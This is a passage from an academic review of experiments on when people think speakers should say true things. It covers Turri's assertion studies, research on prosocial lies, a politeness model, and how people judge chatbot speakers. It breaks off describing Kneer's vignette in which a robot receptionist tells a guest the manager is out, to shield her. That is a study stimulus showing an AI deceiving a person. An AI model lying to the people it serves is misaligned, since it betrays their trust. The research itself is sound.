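*Descartes's Schism, Locke's Reunion* (Turri and Buckwalter, 2017) used stories that avoid this problem. It mainly addressed a dispute about whether knowledge depends partly on practical matters, such as how much you stand to lose if you are wrong. Some philosophers hold that it does. Others hold that knowledge depends only on truth, belief and evidence, and that high stakes affect our judgements about it only indirectly, for instance by making us doubt that the evidence is good enough. The dispute matters for assertion because, if high stakes make it harder to know something, the knowledge rule forbids more assertions when the stakes are high.

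Earlier experiments had found that stakes had either no effect or a modest effect on whether people credit someone with knowledge. Turri and Buckwalter pointed out that these experiments mostly varied the stakes and assumed that participants had understood the stories as intended. They instead asked participants to rate how important the situation was, as well as other features of it, and left out facts that an ordinary observer wouldn't have.

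In one of the stories, which Turri describes in his review, Christina is a barista who updates a coffee shop's menu each day. Some customers have severe nut allergies. Christina notices a pattern in the supplier's shipments which strongly suggests that the latest coffee contains no traces of pine nuts. Participants judged whether she should write on the menu that the coffee contains no pine nuts. They also judged whether this was true, whether she believed it, had good evidence for it and knew it, and how important it was. Across the stories in this set of studies, the knowledge judgement predicted the "should" judgement most strongly. Turri and Buckwalter concluded that stakes and importance have at best a modest and indirect connection with knowledge.

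This is better evidence than the prosecutor story, since participants were as uncertain as Christina. It still doesn't quite isolate assertion, because writing "no pine nuts" on a menu that allergic customers rely on is a safety decision as well as a statement. Turri and Buckwalter themselves found that judgements about what somebody should *do* are closely tied to judgements about what she knows. A participant who was worried about the customers could also have expressed this by denying that Christina knew. The stakes would then have influenced the answer, but their influence would have appeared in the statistics as an effect of knowledge.

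Some theories predict that stakes affect whether a speaker may assert something, but not whether the assertion succeeds. Tebben, in *Assertions and Their Function* (2021), argues that a speaker may assert something only if doing so would improve the hearer's position with regard to the truth and the speaker's justification is good enough for whatever the hearer is likely to use the assertion for. On this view, truth makes an assertion good. Christina would therefore need stronger evidence to tell an allergic customer that the coffee is nut-free than to tell a curious one, but her statement would be good in both cases only if the coffee had no nuts in it.

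Tebben's view fits the prosecutor result surprisingly well. If participants took "should" to ask whether the assertion would be good in this sense, the prosecutor had no reason to affect their answers, because Maria's claim to own the watch is just as false when a neighbour asks. Marsili and Wiegmann found that most people understand "should say" in terms of the speaker's interests. If participants read it that way, the result is harder to explain, because a false answer is more dangerous for Maria when a prosecutor asks. A test of whether stakes affect permission would need to ask whether the speaker *may* make the statement, vary the stakes, and leave participants unsure whether the statement is true. Turri's stakes experiments with Maria only varied the stakes.

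### Rating the other faults directly

Turri acknowledged that the 2013 experiments were also limited because participants never rated how serious the situation was, or how moral or polite the statement would be. Turri collected these ratings in two experiments in *The Distinctive “Should” of Assertability* (2017).

In the first, 200 people in the United States read one of four versions of the watch story, in which the inventory was right or wrong and the questioner was the idle neighbour or the federal prosecutor. They first rated whether Maria should say she has the watch. On the next screen they rated whether that statement would be false, immoral, irrational, impolite and illegal, with the five words in random order. Finally they rated whether the situation was potentially very serious for her. Every rating used a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

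The second experiment used a new story and 104 new participants. Angelo and his son are camping during deer-hunting season when they hear two loud bangs. In one version the bangs are a hunter's gunshots, and in the other they are a vehicle backfiring. The son asks whether they were gunshots, and participants rated whether Angelo should say that they were. Turri dropped the seriousness question and replaced "illegal" with "foolish", because the law was irrelevant to the story and people might think it foolish to scare a child with false information.

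The table gives the average ratings.

| Rating of the claim | Watch: claim false | Watch: claim true | Gunshots: claim false | Gunshots: claim true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker should make it | 3.04 | 6.36 | 2.55 | 5.82 |
| False | 5.77 | 1.41 | 6.15 | 1.67 |
| Immoral | 3.32 | 1.42 | 3.53 | 1.59 |
| Irrational | 3.58 | 1.47 | 3.74 | 1.53 |
| Impolite | 3.52 | 1.43 | 3.26 | 1.80 |
| Illegal | 2.91 | 1.33 | not asked | not asked |
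| Foolish | not asked | not asked | 4.28 | 1.61 |

As Turri intended, participants thought the situation was much more serious for Maria when a prosecutor was asking, but their answers about what she should say did not differ significantly. This addresses a weakness of the 2013 result, which left open the possibility that participants had not noticed the stakes.

The averages alone are some evidence against Pagin's worry. When Maria's claim was false, participants on average leaned towards saying that she should not make it, but also towards denying that it would be immoral, irrational, impolite or illegal (all four averages were below the midpoint of 4). Many people therefore seem to have objected to the claim without finding much else wrong with it. The exception was foolishness in the gunshot story, where the average was slightly above the midpoint.

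Turri then used linear regression, which estimates how much one rating changes with each of several others while the rest stay fixed. The ratings of immorality, irrationality, impoliteness and illegality were too closely correlated for a regression to separate them reliably, so he averaged them into one score for each participant. He did the same in the second experiment, with foolishness in place of illegality.

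The standardised weights, which put all the ratings on a common scale so that one can compare them, were as follows:

| Predictor of the "should" rating | Watch story | Gunshot story |
|---|---|---|
| Falsity | −.555 | −.804 |
| Composite of the other faults | −.366 | .024 (not significant) |
| Seriousness | .072 (not significant) | not asked |

A weight of −.555 means that, for two participants whose other answers were the same, the regression predicts a "should" rating about half a standard deviation lower for the one whose falsity rating was a standard deviation higher. Age and gender made no significant difference in either experiment. Together, the predictors accounted for 72% of the variation in "should" ratings in the watch story and 63% in the gunshot story.

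Turri concluded that people's judgements about assertion are especially sensitive to truth and do not reduce to judgements about morality, rationality, manners or law. He never claimed that these other considerations were irrelevant, and they clearly mattered in the watch story.

### How many points each fault accounts for

The figures below are in points on the seven-point scale, which are easier to picture than standardised weights. Turri doesn't report these figures himself, but they follow by simple arithmetic from his published averages and unstandardised weights.

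In the watch story, the average "should" rating was 3.3 points lower when the claim was false. The average falsity rating was 4.36 points higher, and each point of falsity went with a 0.479-point drop in the "should" rating, so falsity accounts for about 2.1 points of the gap (0.479 × 4.36). The composite averaged 1.93 points higher, and each of its points went with a 0.506-point drop, so it accounts for about 1.0 point (0.506 × 1.93). The other predictors and whatever the regression leaves unexplained make up the remaining quarter of a point or so.

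The gap in the gunshot story was also 3.3 points, and falsity accounts for about 3.2 of them (0.718 × 4.48). The composite rose by about 2.1 points, but its weight was 0.033, so it contributed less than a tenth of a point, in the opposite direction to the gap.

So the other faults account for nearly a third of the gap in one story and none of it in the other. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the composite's two weights. The composites may have measured different things. Half of the people who read the watch story imagined a false answer to a federal prosecutor, and their composite included a rating of illegality, whereas nobody in the gunshot story was at legal risk.

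Turri's 2016 book contains what seems to be an earlier analysis of the watch experiment, which supports this to some extent. It reports separate estimates for each of the qualities that he later merged. Falsity was the strongest predictor whether the stakes were low or high. Politeness also mattered when Maria was talking to the neighbour, but rationality and legality mattered instead when she was talking to the prosecutor. Morality didn't contribute significantly in either case. The qualities that mattered besides falsity are those one would expect in each conversation, which suggests that participants took them into account when they decided what Maria should say.

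The details are uncertain, though, because dividing the participants by stakes leaves about 100 in each group, which is few for separating the effects of correlated ratings. Turri merged the ratings in the published version for this reason. A quality that is significant in only one group may also have had a similar effect in both. The published composite doesn't resolve this, because it gives no separate estimate for politeness or morality. In the watch story, half of the composite consists of irrationality and illegality, so its weight doesn't measure how much people care about politeness.

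### Falsity brings the other faults with it

Participants were more inclined to call the same words immoral, irrational and impolite when the words were false, which complicates any attempt to divide the 3.3 points between truth and the other faults. Turri randomly assigned people to the true and false versions, so changing the truth caused the whole gap, including the point that the regression attributes to the composite in the watch story. Falsity seems to have produced that point by making the statement look worse in other ways.

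Pagin's worry has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that people object to false assertions partly because they find them somewhat rude, unwise or morally wrong, and the watch experiment is consistent with this. The strong form is that truth would make no difference after accounting for these other faults, and both experiments count against it.

How strongly they count against it depends on whether the ratings measured what their labels suggest. Turri's published standard errors imply that the other predictors account for about half of the variation in the falsity ratings in both experiments. The regression can estimate the separate effect of falsity only from the other half, which comes from people whose falsity ratings differed from what their other ratings would predict, such as those who thought the claim false but perfectly polite.

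Other studies also suggest that falsity affects ratings of qualities that are, in theory, unrelated to it. In his book, Turri describes an experiment about Mario, a personnel manager who consults a very accurate list to check whether his company employs someone with a certain name. When the list was right, people overwhelmingly said that Mario's evidence was very good. When it was wrong, very few did, although he had consulted the same list. Related experiments found the same pattern when people judged whether a belief was justified, rational, responsible or reasonable. Irrationality is one of the four ratings in Turri's composite, so the composite may partly have measured falsity.

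*The importance of being earnest* analysed 1,069 people's answers about a dice game and found a similar effect. Participants read that Anna and Kate were rolling dice to decide who would drive home from a party. Sue announces the result when only Anna has rolled. The chance that Sue is right ranges from 0% to 100%, depending on Anna's roll. If the outcome is still open, Kate's roll then settles it. Each participant answered one of six questions, such as whether Sue's statement was true, whether it was natural in the context, or whether she was justified in making it.

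People gave higher ratings for naturalness and justification when Sue turned out to be right, even if she had been guessing. The researchers had expected both ratings to depend only on her evidence. Each participant answered only one of the six questions, so nobody could have adjusted a rating of naturalness to match an earlier rating of truth. The researchers suggest two explanations. People may have replaced a difficult question with the easier one of whether the statement was true, or they may have judged Sue's decision by how it turned out, which psychologists call outcome bias.

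Either explanation could apply to Turri's participants. Someone who isn't sure how to rate the politeness of telling a neighbour about a watch may base the rating on whether the claim is false. The regression would then attribute some of the effect of falsity to the composite and underestimate how much truth matters.

The error could also go the other way. The stories state outright whether the claim is true, so falsity is easy to rate, whereas participants had to work out what would make Maria's remark immoral. When a regression includes two correlated ratings, one clear and one vague, it tends to attribute some of the vague rating's effect to the clear one. Participants had also answered the "should" question before they rated anything else, and some may have chosen their later ratings to fit that answer. We can't tell from the weights which of these errors was larger.

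### Qualities the experiments left out

None of the ratings measured whether the statement would help the person who asked. Maria's neighbour wants to know about her collection, and Angelo's son wants to know what the bangs were. A false answer would help neither of them, even though it isn't especially rude, immoral or illegal. If participants objected to the false claims because they were unhelpful, the regression would have attributed that objection to falsity.

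Participants also didn't rate whether Maria knew that she had the watch, or how good her evidence was. According to Turri's review, one of his earlier studies found that truth affected judgements about how people should behave by affecting judgements about what they knew. The falsity weights might therefore reflect a concern with knowledge, which would fit the knowledge rule Turri defends, so they can't be used to support the truth rule over the knowledge rule.

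Readers of the gunshot story are never told what Angelo thinks the bangs were. A reader who has just learned that they came from an exhaust might assume that Angelo could tell. Calling them gunshots would then be a lie, which all four rules for asserting forbid. The average immorality rating for the false version was below the midpoint, so most participants probably didn't imagine a lie. Still, the story is a weaker test of innocent falsehood than the watch story, where Maria has consulted her inventory, and it is the one in which falsity seemed to explain everything.

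More importantly, neither story made the true statement rude or harmful. When the claims were true, the average rating for every fault was below 2 on the seven-point scale, so participants who preferred the true statement didn't have to give up politeness or morality. The regressions can estimate how much falsity matters among people who differ in how rude they find a false statement, but not what the same people would choose if the truth were hurtful and the falsehood kind. The weights of −.555 and −.366 therefore don't show how much kindness people would give up for truth. Measuring that requires experiments in which the two conflict.

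Even where the statistics favour truth, they don't show what sort of "should" people had in mind. Turri argues that an assertion can break the knowledge rule without being immoral, imprudent, irrational, impolite or illegal. He thinks the only familiar kind of rule left is one that makes assertion the practice it is, as the rules of chess make chess the game it is. But he leaves out the success reading, on which Maria's false claim would fail in its aim without breaking any rule. The strong effect of falsity on "should" ratings is also what we would expect on that reading.

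Turri is more cautious about the psychology in the 2017 paper. People might have a special way of evaluating assertions, as he suspects they have a special feeling for beauty. Or they might apply a general "should" and have learned from their culture to look mainly at truth when judging assertions. He compares this second possibility to legal judgements, which he can distinguish from moral ones even though they come with no particular feeling. His experiments weren't designed to decide between the two, and he thinks assertion would have a rule about truth in either case. But the second possibility leaves more room for Pagin's worry, because a habit of looking mainly at truth could weaken when something else in the situation matters more.

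## Experiments in which the true answer is unkind or harmful

Turri's participants never had to choose between truth and kindness. What to say is harder to judge when a friend asks whether you liked her bad poem, because the truth will hurt her and a compliment won't. People should still prefer the honest reply here if truth has priority, but not if they normally favour true answers only because these also tend to be kind and useful.

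A compliment on the poem would be a white lie (psychologists often say "prosocial lie"), a falsehood told to spare or benefit the hearer. Unlike Maria's false claim about her watch, it breaks all four rules for asserting, because the speaker knows it is false. People who approve of a white lie therefore can't just be applying a lenient rule about evidence. They must think that something else outweighs the rule, or that there is no such rule.

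### Judging people who lie to help

Levine and Schweitzer (2014), in *Are liars ethical?*, set honesty against kindness in a game. A Sender learns that a random number generator has picked 4, and then tells a Receiver which number it picked, truthfully or not. The Receiver has no other information and usually chooses the number in the message. If she chooses 4, the Sender gets $2 and the Receiver gets nothing. If she chooses any other number, the Sender gets $1.75 and the Receiver gets $1. Lying therefore usually costs the Sender 25 cents and earns the Receiver $1.

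In the first study, 196 people learned what one Sender had done and rated him on seven-point scales. The liar scored 5.03 for moral character and the truth-teller 4.30. Participants also rated the liar as less honest (3.50 against 5.06), so they had noticed the lie.

But the truth-teller had kept an extra 25 cents, and participants may have been objecting to his greed. In the second study, with 211 people, Levine and Schweitzer reversed the payoffs for half of the Senders, so that honesty helped the Receiver and lying helped the Sender. Honest Senders scored higher than liars (4.98 against 3.97), but the gap was larger between Senders who meant to help the Receiver and selfish ones (5.21 against 3.71). When honesty and good intentions conflicted, the generous liar scored higher than the selfish truth-teller (4.80 against 4.31), a difference that only just reached statistical significance.

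The third study also included lies that cost the Sender nothing and lies that did nothing for the Receiver. Whether the Sender lost money made no difference to the 269 participants, but whether the Receiver gained made a large one:

| Effect of lying on the Receiver | Moral character of Senders who told the truth | Moral character of Senders who lied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.64 | 3.62 |
| She gains $1 | 3.90 | 4.88 |

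People rated truth-tellers one point higher than liars when the lie benefited no one, but one point lower when the lie earned the Receiver a dollar. The honest message led to the same payments in every version, yet people thought less of the Sender for it if he could have helped by lying. This is good evidence that truth can affect a moral judgement without taking priority over other considerations.

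In this game, however, the truth is of almost no use to the Receiver. Nobody needs to know which number a machine picked, and the Receiver could only lose a dollar by acting on it. A poet, by contrast, might want to know that her poem is bad so that she can rewrite it or decide not to read it at a wedding.

The ratings also suggest that people find it hard to judge honesty separately from kindness. Liars who had helped the Receiver scored 3.83 for honesty, compared with 2.99 for liars who hadn't, although both had told the same sort of lie. In Turri's experiments the influence ran the other way, with falsity making a statement look worse in other respects.

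### Trusting people who lie to help

In *Prosocial lies*, Levine and Schweitzer (2015) tested whether people would risk their own money on someone who had told a white lie. In the trust game, a participant either keeps a dollar or passes it to a partner. A passed dollar grows to three, and the partner then either returns half of the money or keeps it all.

The partner had previously been a Sender in a similar game about a coin flip. Among 121 participants, 56% passed the dollar if the partner had told them a lie that was likely to earn them money, compared with 32% if he had told them a truth that was likely to earn them nothing. Gratitude can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern was similar among 257 people who had only seen how the partner treated someone else (39% against 21%).

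Again, the honest partners had also been selfish. When Levine and Schweitzer varied honesty and intentions separately, 48% of participants passed the money to a liar who had meant to help, and 47% passed it to a truth-teller who had meant to help. When the partner had been selfish, 24% passed it to a liar and 26% to a truth-teller. Lying seemed to make no difference to whether people passed the money, although they said they trusted the honest partners slightly more.

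The last study varied what participants had to trust the partner to do. They read about a partner who, in four earlier rounds, had either always lied to help the Receiver or always told the truth. Some then played the trust game, where 57% trusted the liar and 40% the truth-teller. The others played a game in which the partner reports whether the amount of money in a jar is odd or even, and earns the most by successfully misreporting it. Participants could rely on the report, earning $1.50 if it was accurate and nothing if it wasn't, or check it and earn $1. In this game, 37% relied on the liar and 57% on the truth-teller.

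People therefore expected the liar to treat them well but were less willing to believe him. Levine has since concluded that any lie, however kind, makes the hearer less likely to believe what the speaker says. Someone judging a single reply could easily miss this effect, since it arises only when the hearer next needs accurate information from the same person.

### Truths that the hearer can't use

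Levine (2022) later studied everyday situations in which the truth might be worth hearing, in *Community standards of deception*. She found that people judge deception to be ethical, and want others to deceive them, when they think it prevents unnecessary harm. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where Levine works, this judgment depends on how much the truth would hurt and whether the hearer could learn or benefit from it in the long run. For example, if a colleague in an ill-fitting suit asks how he looks just before an important presentation and can't change first, many people think an honest answer would only harm him.

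In one of Levine's experiments, participants read about a manager with a list of employees to lay off within the next month. On a Friday afternoon, an employee on the list asks the manager about the reorganisation. Just under 23% of participants said it would be acceptable for the manager to lie, but 52% said so when the employee was getting married the next day.

The wedding very probably caused the increase, because the two versions differ in how much harm the truth would do that weekend. But the employee would find out within weeks anyway. Participants who would let the manager lie to avoid spoiling a honeymoon might object if he hid the layoff until the employee had turned down another job.

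Levine also identified eight kinds of situation in which most participants considered lying ethical. In three, the hearer is emotionally fragile, close to death, or likely to be confused by the truth. In two, the lie helps someone save face in public or concentrate on something important. In the other three, the matter is trivial, subjective, or beyond the hearer's control. A compliment on a bad poem fits at least one of these situations, since a poem's quality is partly a matter of taste. Such compliments are therefore a weak test of how people feel about falsehood, because some people may not regard "I liked it" as clearly false.

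### A model of polite speech

Most of these experiments contrast an honest answer with a lie, but a speaker can usually say something in between. Yoon, Tessler, Goodman and Frank (2020) proposed a mathematical model of how people choose what to say, in which a speaker wants to inform the hearer, make her feel good, and appear to care about both. The model belongs to the Rational Speech Act framework, in which speakers choose their words by predicting what hearers will infer from them.

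*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) describes an earlier version from 2016, which included only the first two goals. The goal of making the hearer feel good encourages white lies, because it makes the speaker more likely to say whatever would lead the hearer to believe something pleasant. The goal of informing the hearer discourages such lies when the truth is unpleasant.

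With the third goal added, and leaving out a small cost for longer comments, the utility of a comment *u* is:

$$U(u) = \omega_{\text{inf}} \ln P(s \mid u) + \omega_{\text{soc}} \, E[V(s) \mid u] + \omega_{\text{pres}} \ln P(\varphi \mid u)$$

In the first term, *s* is the true quality of the poem, and P(s | u) is the probability that the poet gives to that quality after hearing the comment. The logarithm is zero if the comment convinces her of the truth and very negative if it convinces her of something else. In the second term, V(s) is how much she values a poem of a given quality, so E[V(s) | u] is how good the comment leads her to think her poem is. The last term concerns the φ that the speaker wants the poet to attribute to her. As *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) explains, φ runs from 0, for someone who cares only about being kind,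 to 1, for someone who cares only about being informative. The three weights ω measure how much each goal matters to the speaker.

Suppose the poem deserves zero out of three hearts, and the speaker wants to seem equally concerned with honesty and kindness. The numbers below are invented for illustration. In the full model, they would follow from the poet's reasoning about why a speaker would choose each comment.

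| Comment | Probability the poet gives to the true rating of 0 hearts | Hearts she expects on average | Probability she gives to the speaker caring equally about both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It was terrible" | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| "It wasn't amazing" | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| "It was amazing" | 0.02 | 2.7 | 0.20 |

If each goal has a weight of one third, the utility of "It wasn't amazing" is (ln 0.30 + 1.0 + ln 0.60) / 3 = (−1.20 + 1.00 − 0.51) / 3 ≈ −0.24. The utility is −0.77 for "It was terrible" and −0.94 for "It was amazing". The vague comment therefore has the highest utility, even though it is neither the most informative nor the kindest.

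The model assumes that people usually, but not always, choose the comment with the highest utility. The probability of each comment is proportional to e raised to the power αU, where α measures how reliably the speaker picks the best one. With α set to 3, different weights give these choices:

| Weights for informing, being kind, and appearing to be both | "It was terrible" | "It wasn't amazing" | "It was amazing" |
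|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 86% | 14% | under 1% |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | under 1% | 5% | 95% |
| one third each | 15% | 75% | 9% |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 52% | 39% | 9% |

In the last row, the speaker cares equally about informing and being kind but not about how she appears, and she says the poem was terrible about half the time. Adding concern for her image makes her strongly prefer the vague comment, because both blunt ones suggest that she cares about only one thing.

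Yoon and colleagues tested the model with stories in which one character gives feedback on another's performance, for example at the piano. According to *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025), which reused the task, the true quality ranged from 0 to 3 hearts, and the speaker wanted to be informative, kind, or both. Participants chose from eight comments, which combined "was" or "wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". For poor performances they often chose negations, such as "wasn't terrible" instead of "bad". Yoon and colleagues reported that their model predicted people's choices very accurately, and better than versions with only some of the three goals.

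The model's good fit supports the idea that people balance these goals when they speak, but it is weak evidence of how much they value truth. Participants knew from the story what the speaker wanted, so someone who chose a flattering comment for a speaker who wanted to be kind may have disapproved of that comment. The researchers also estimated the model's weights from the same choices they used to measure its fit.

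The formula also has no penalty for falsity itself. A lie loses utility only because it misinforms the hearer or gives her the wrong impression of the speaker. The model doesn't fit very well with someone who refuses to say anything false, however the hearer would interpret it.

### People who refuse to lie

Some people seem to refuse to lie even when lying would benefit everyone involved. In *Does telling white lies signal pro-social preferences?*, Biziou-van-Pol, Haenen and colleagues (2015) placed 1,212 people in one of two groups and asked them to report which group they were in. In one version, telling the truth earned them and another participant 10 cents each, while lying earned them both 15 cents. The other participant made no decisions, so the lie couldn't lead anyone into a bad choice, yet 17% told the truth.

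In the other version, lying reduced the speaker's payment from 10 cents to 9 but raised the other participant's from 10 to 30, and 77% told the truth. Telling the truth now also paid the speaker a cent more, so the higher rate should not be read as a much stronger preference for honesty. Afterwards, participants played another game in which they could pay to benefit a stranger. Truth-tellers from this version were less cooperative than liars, but truth-tellers from the version in which lying would have helped everyone were more cooperative. A similar pattern appeared when participants could give money away, though some of those differences were of borderline significance.

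The truth-tellers in the two versions therefore seem to have been different sorts of people. Many in the costly version may just have been saving a cent, while some of the 17% probably had a principled objection to lying. An average rating of white lies doesn't show this kind of disagreement, because it could be the same whether most people mildly approve of a lie and a few strongly object, or nobody cares much.

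The same person may also weigh kindness differently at different times. In *Lying Because We Care*, Lupoli, Jampol and Oveis (2017) had participants give feedback to the writer of a poor essay and found that compassion made people more likely to tell prosocial lies.

### Hearers who want the truth

Speakers and observers may approve of a lie that the hearer would resent. Chicago Booth's *When lying helps, and when it hurts* describes research by Levine, Lupoli and Adam Eric Greenberg, who found that well-intentioned lies can provoke strong resentment unless they clearly benefit the person deceived, for example by earning that person money. The lies that Levine and Schweitzer used did earn the hearer money, so their results probably overstate how much people like white lies in general. A friend who praises a bad poem has to guess that the poet would rather feel good than improve, and may well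 be wrong.

Levine's research on unnecessary harm partly answers this objection. She asked some participants to imagine being the speaker, others the person lied to, and others an outside judge. In all three groups, a majority endorsed lying when the truth would cause considerable immediate harm and have little long-term value. One participant wanted friends to be honest about her appearance while she was still at home and could change, but not once she was out. So hearers approve of some lies, depending on whether they could have acted on the truth.

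It also matters whether the speaker could avoid the choice. In the number game, the Sender had to name a number and couldn't decline to answer or say something vague. Some people who preferred the generous liar might have preferred a Sender who kept quiet. With the poem, a speaker can say that it wasn't amazing, or praise the one good line, without saying anything false.

Evasive or vague answers don't always work. Levine, in an example reported by Chicago Booth, describes a patient who takes comfort in hearing that she might beat her cancer, although medically she has no chance. A doctor who avoids the subject gives her no comfort, and the lack of a prognosis may worry her more. In the politeness model, a hearer who knows what the speaker wants can also often work out the truth from a vague answer. A poet who knows that her friend is always kind may learn quite a lot from "It wasn't amazing".

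### Ethical lies and what a speaker should say

Levine's participants weren't asked quite the question that Turri asked about Maria. Levine and Schweitzer's participants mostly judged the liar's character and whether the decision was moral. Participants given the layoff story judged whether lying would be acceptable. Someone could think that the manager may lie to the employee before the wedding, and that only a decent person would bother to, but still think he should tell the truth.

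Turri, who thinks that assertion has its own "should", could also accept all of these results. On his view, the generous Sender did the right thing overall but still made an improper assertion, which fits with participants rating him as both more moral and less honest. But if a dollar can outweigh this separate standard, the standard isn't a reliable guide to people's overall verdicts. An experimenter could test whether people still apply it at all when the truth hurts by giving them stories of that kind, asking them Turri's question, and having them rate falsity, immorality and impoliteness as he did.

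The evidence suggests that overall moral verdicts still favor truth when it is merely unwelcome, but may not when it would hurt the hearer without being of any use to her. In Levine's layoff scenario, more than three-quarters of participants did not accept a lie when the manager had no reason to wait, and nearly half still did not accept one when the wedding provided a reason. Participants favored the lie more clearly in the number game, where the truth was worth nothing to the Receiver and the lie was worth a dollar. Most unkind truths are probably closer to the layoff news, because the hearer can do something with them.

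## Story experiments in which the speaker is a chatbot or robot

In all of the experiments so far, the speakers were people. The most direct evidence on whether people judge AI speakers differently comes from Markus Kneer, who ran the stopped-clock experiments and now works at the University of Graz. His team asked more than 3,000 people to imagine standing at an airport counter, asking which gate their flight to Paris leaves from, and hearing that it is gate 42. According to the University of Graz, the answer came in four versions:

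| Basis for the clerk's answer | Is the answer right? | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| A guess | No | Most people disliked it |
| A guess | Yes | Most people disliked it |
| The flight normally leaves from gate 42 | Perhaps not | Successful, even if wrong |
| The clerk knows the gate | Yes | Successful |

These reactions fit the earlier results for human speakers, in which people excused a false statement if the speaker had good evidence but still faulted a poorly supported one that happened to be true. Kneer says, however, that people considered a chatbot's answer successful only if it was entirely correct and truthful. If so, people who rate AI answers may be less tolerant of falsehood than the studies of human speakers suggest.

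It is too early to put much weight on this finding. The university's account is a press article about a preliminary study, and it doesn't give the exact question, the number of participants who read about the chatbot, or any percentages. Nearly everybody might have objected to the chatbot's well-grounded mistake, or only a slim majority. HERA's *NIHAI*, a progress report from the European research programme that supports Kneer's project, lists the comparison of chatbots with human speakers among studies whose papers are still in preparation. Another of those studies looks at how training on human feedback relates to norms of assertion.

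The press article also leaves out how people judged a chatbot that guessed correctly. This matters because "correct and truthful" could describe either the truth rule, which allows a lucky guess, or the knowledge rule, which forbids it.

The word "successful" is puzzling too. Kneer and Marsili argue that an assertion needs truth to succeed and good evidence to be permissible, but participants here apparently called a clerk's false answer successful. Participants may have understood "successful" to mean something like "acceptable", or the article may be loosely summarising a different question. If they did take the word literally, the chatbot result wouldn't show that they thought the chatbot had broken a rule.

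### Why people might be stricter with a chatbot

People may apply a factive norm to machines and a non-factive one to each other. A clerk would then be allowed to say whatever her evidence supports, but a chatbot only what is true, or only what it knows. This would be stricter than the standard Evans and colleagues proposed for AI systems, which is to avoid "negligent falsehoods."

People might instead apply the same rule to both speakers but expect more of the chatbot. A clerk who has worked at the airport for years has a fairly good reason to name the usual gate. A chatbot that names the usual gate when it could presumably have checked the live departures data looks badly designed. Participants could therefore follow a justified-belief rule and still reject the chatbot's answer, because they think a machine should have better evidence.

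A third explanation is that people treat chatbots as instruments. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, suggests that language models might be like reliable clocks. We learn the time from a clock without taking its word for it. If the clock on June's platform is wrong, we don't ask whether it had good reasons for showing 5.30. People who thought of the chatbot this way would say it had failed, without thinking it had done anything impermissible.

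Finally, people may excuse the clerk but not the chatbot. This is the excuse defence from the debate about human speakers. Defenders of factive rules could use it to argue that a truth rule applies to everyone and is easier to see with machines because people don't feel sorry for them. But only about a fifth of Marsili and Wiegmann's participants excused Maria in this way. If people judge clerks as they judged Maria, excuses would explain only part of the large gap between the clerk and the chatbot.

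To separate these explanations, an experimenter could have a clerk, a chatbot and an electronic departures board all give the gate listed in the same database. In the false version, the airport has changed the gate a minute earlier and the database doesn't show it yet. The story would state that no better information was available to any of them. Participants would then say whether the answer was permissible, whether giving it broke a rule, whether the speaker was to blame, and whether it had done its job, with the option of saying that a question doesn't apply. The explanations predict different answers:

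| Explanation | Prediction for the false answer |
|---|---|
| Truth rule for machines only | Permissible for the clerk, not for the chatbot |
| Higher expectations of machines | Permissible for both, because the chatbot could not have done better |
| Machines as instruments | The chatbot failed at its job, like the board, but questions about permission don't apply to either |
| Excuses for people only | Both broke a rule, but only the clerk is excusable |

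Adding a story in which the machine makes a lucky guess would show whether any rule for machines concerned truth or knowledge. Different explanations could also be true of different participants, so the experimenter would need to look at each person's answers to the whole set of questions, not only the averages.

Kneer's group has used a similar control in research on trust. HERA describes a preprint by Kneer, Loi and Christen that compares trust in an AI system with trust in an equally capable human expert. How well people calibrated their trust varied considerably by domain, so a clear result about airport gates might not hold in another domain, such as medical advice.

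### Whether chatbots assert anything

The instrument explanation resembles some philosophers' view that chatbots don't make assertions at all. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe things, and that the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. They think that a language model with no further training fails the first requirement, and that a model trained to be correct may meet it but still fails the second.

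A sanction here can be as mild as a loss of credibility. According to Williams and Bayne's *Chatting with Bots* (2024), Butlin and Viebahn think chatbots partly meet this requirement, because users can track a chatbot's reliability and training on human feedback may make some chatbots sensitive to judgements of their credibility. Butlin and Viebahn still think even advanced chatbots fail a further condition, which concerns the loss of credibility itself.

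Almotahari also concludes that present-day language models can't assert, but by a different argument. Cooperative speakers take account of what the other person is trying to find out, which Almotahari counts as a kind of respect. On this view, we owe respect in return to anyone who shows it to us in a joint activity. We don't owe it to present-day language models, so they can't be showing it to us and therefore aren't cooperative speakers. That rules out assertion, which at its best passes on knowledge through cooperation.

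The argument is weakest where it infers what chatbots are doing from what we owe them. A critic could say that a chatbot takes account of a passenger's question in every way that helps her find the gate, although nobody owes the chatbot anything. Almotahari replies that a state that created no such obligation would be too unlike respect to play the same role in the theory. This may be right about respect, but one can still doubt that the passenger needs respect to learn where to go. Freiman and Miller, whom Almotahari quotes, ask why an airport loudspeaker announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does, since travellers learn the same thing in the same way.

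Ordinary users tend to talk as though chatbots do assert. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, imagines a user who complains that a film did not start at eight, although the assistant had said it would, and gets an apology. Löhr thinks we have no other vocabulary for such exchanges. Normally, someone who tells you when a film starts is responsible to you for the truth of what they say, but it is unclear who is responsible when the speaker is a chatbot. Löhr concludes that we must either broaden our idea of responsibility or accept that chatbots don't really speak, and prefers the first option.

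Researchers can study people's ratings without settling this dispute. A clerk or a screen can present "Gate 42" as true, and in either case people can judge whether it was a good thing to say. Likewise, preference training uses raters' choices whatever philosophers call the answers. The dispute matters more for interpreting the ratings, because someone who thinks only people can break rules of assertion may still mark a chatbot down for being wrong.

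### Robots that lie

In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) compared human and artificial speakers in a story about a hotel in London. Ken, the receptionist, is either an experienced employee or an advanced robot that can make its own decisions. A guest asks to speak to the manager. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and does not want anyone to disturb her, so he says she isn't in the hotel. In one version she is in her office, and in the other she has gone out without Ken's knowledge, so his statement is true by accident.

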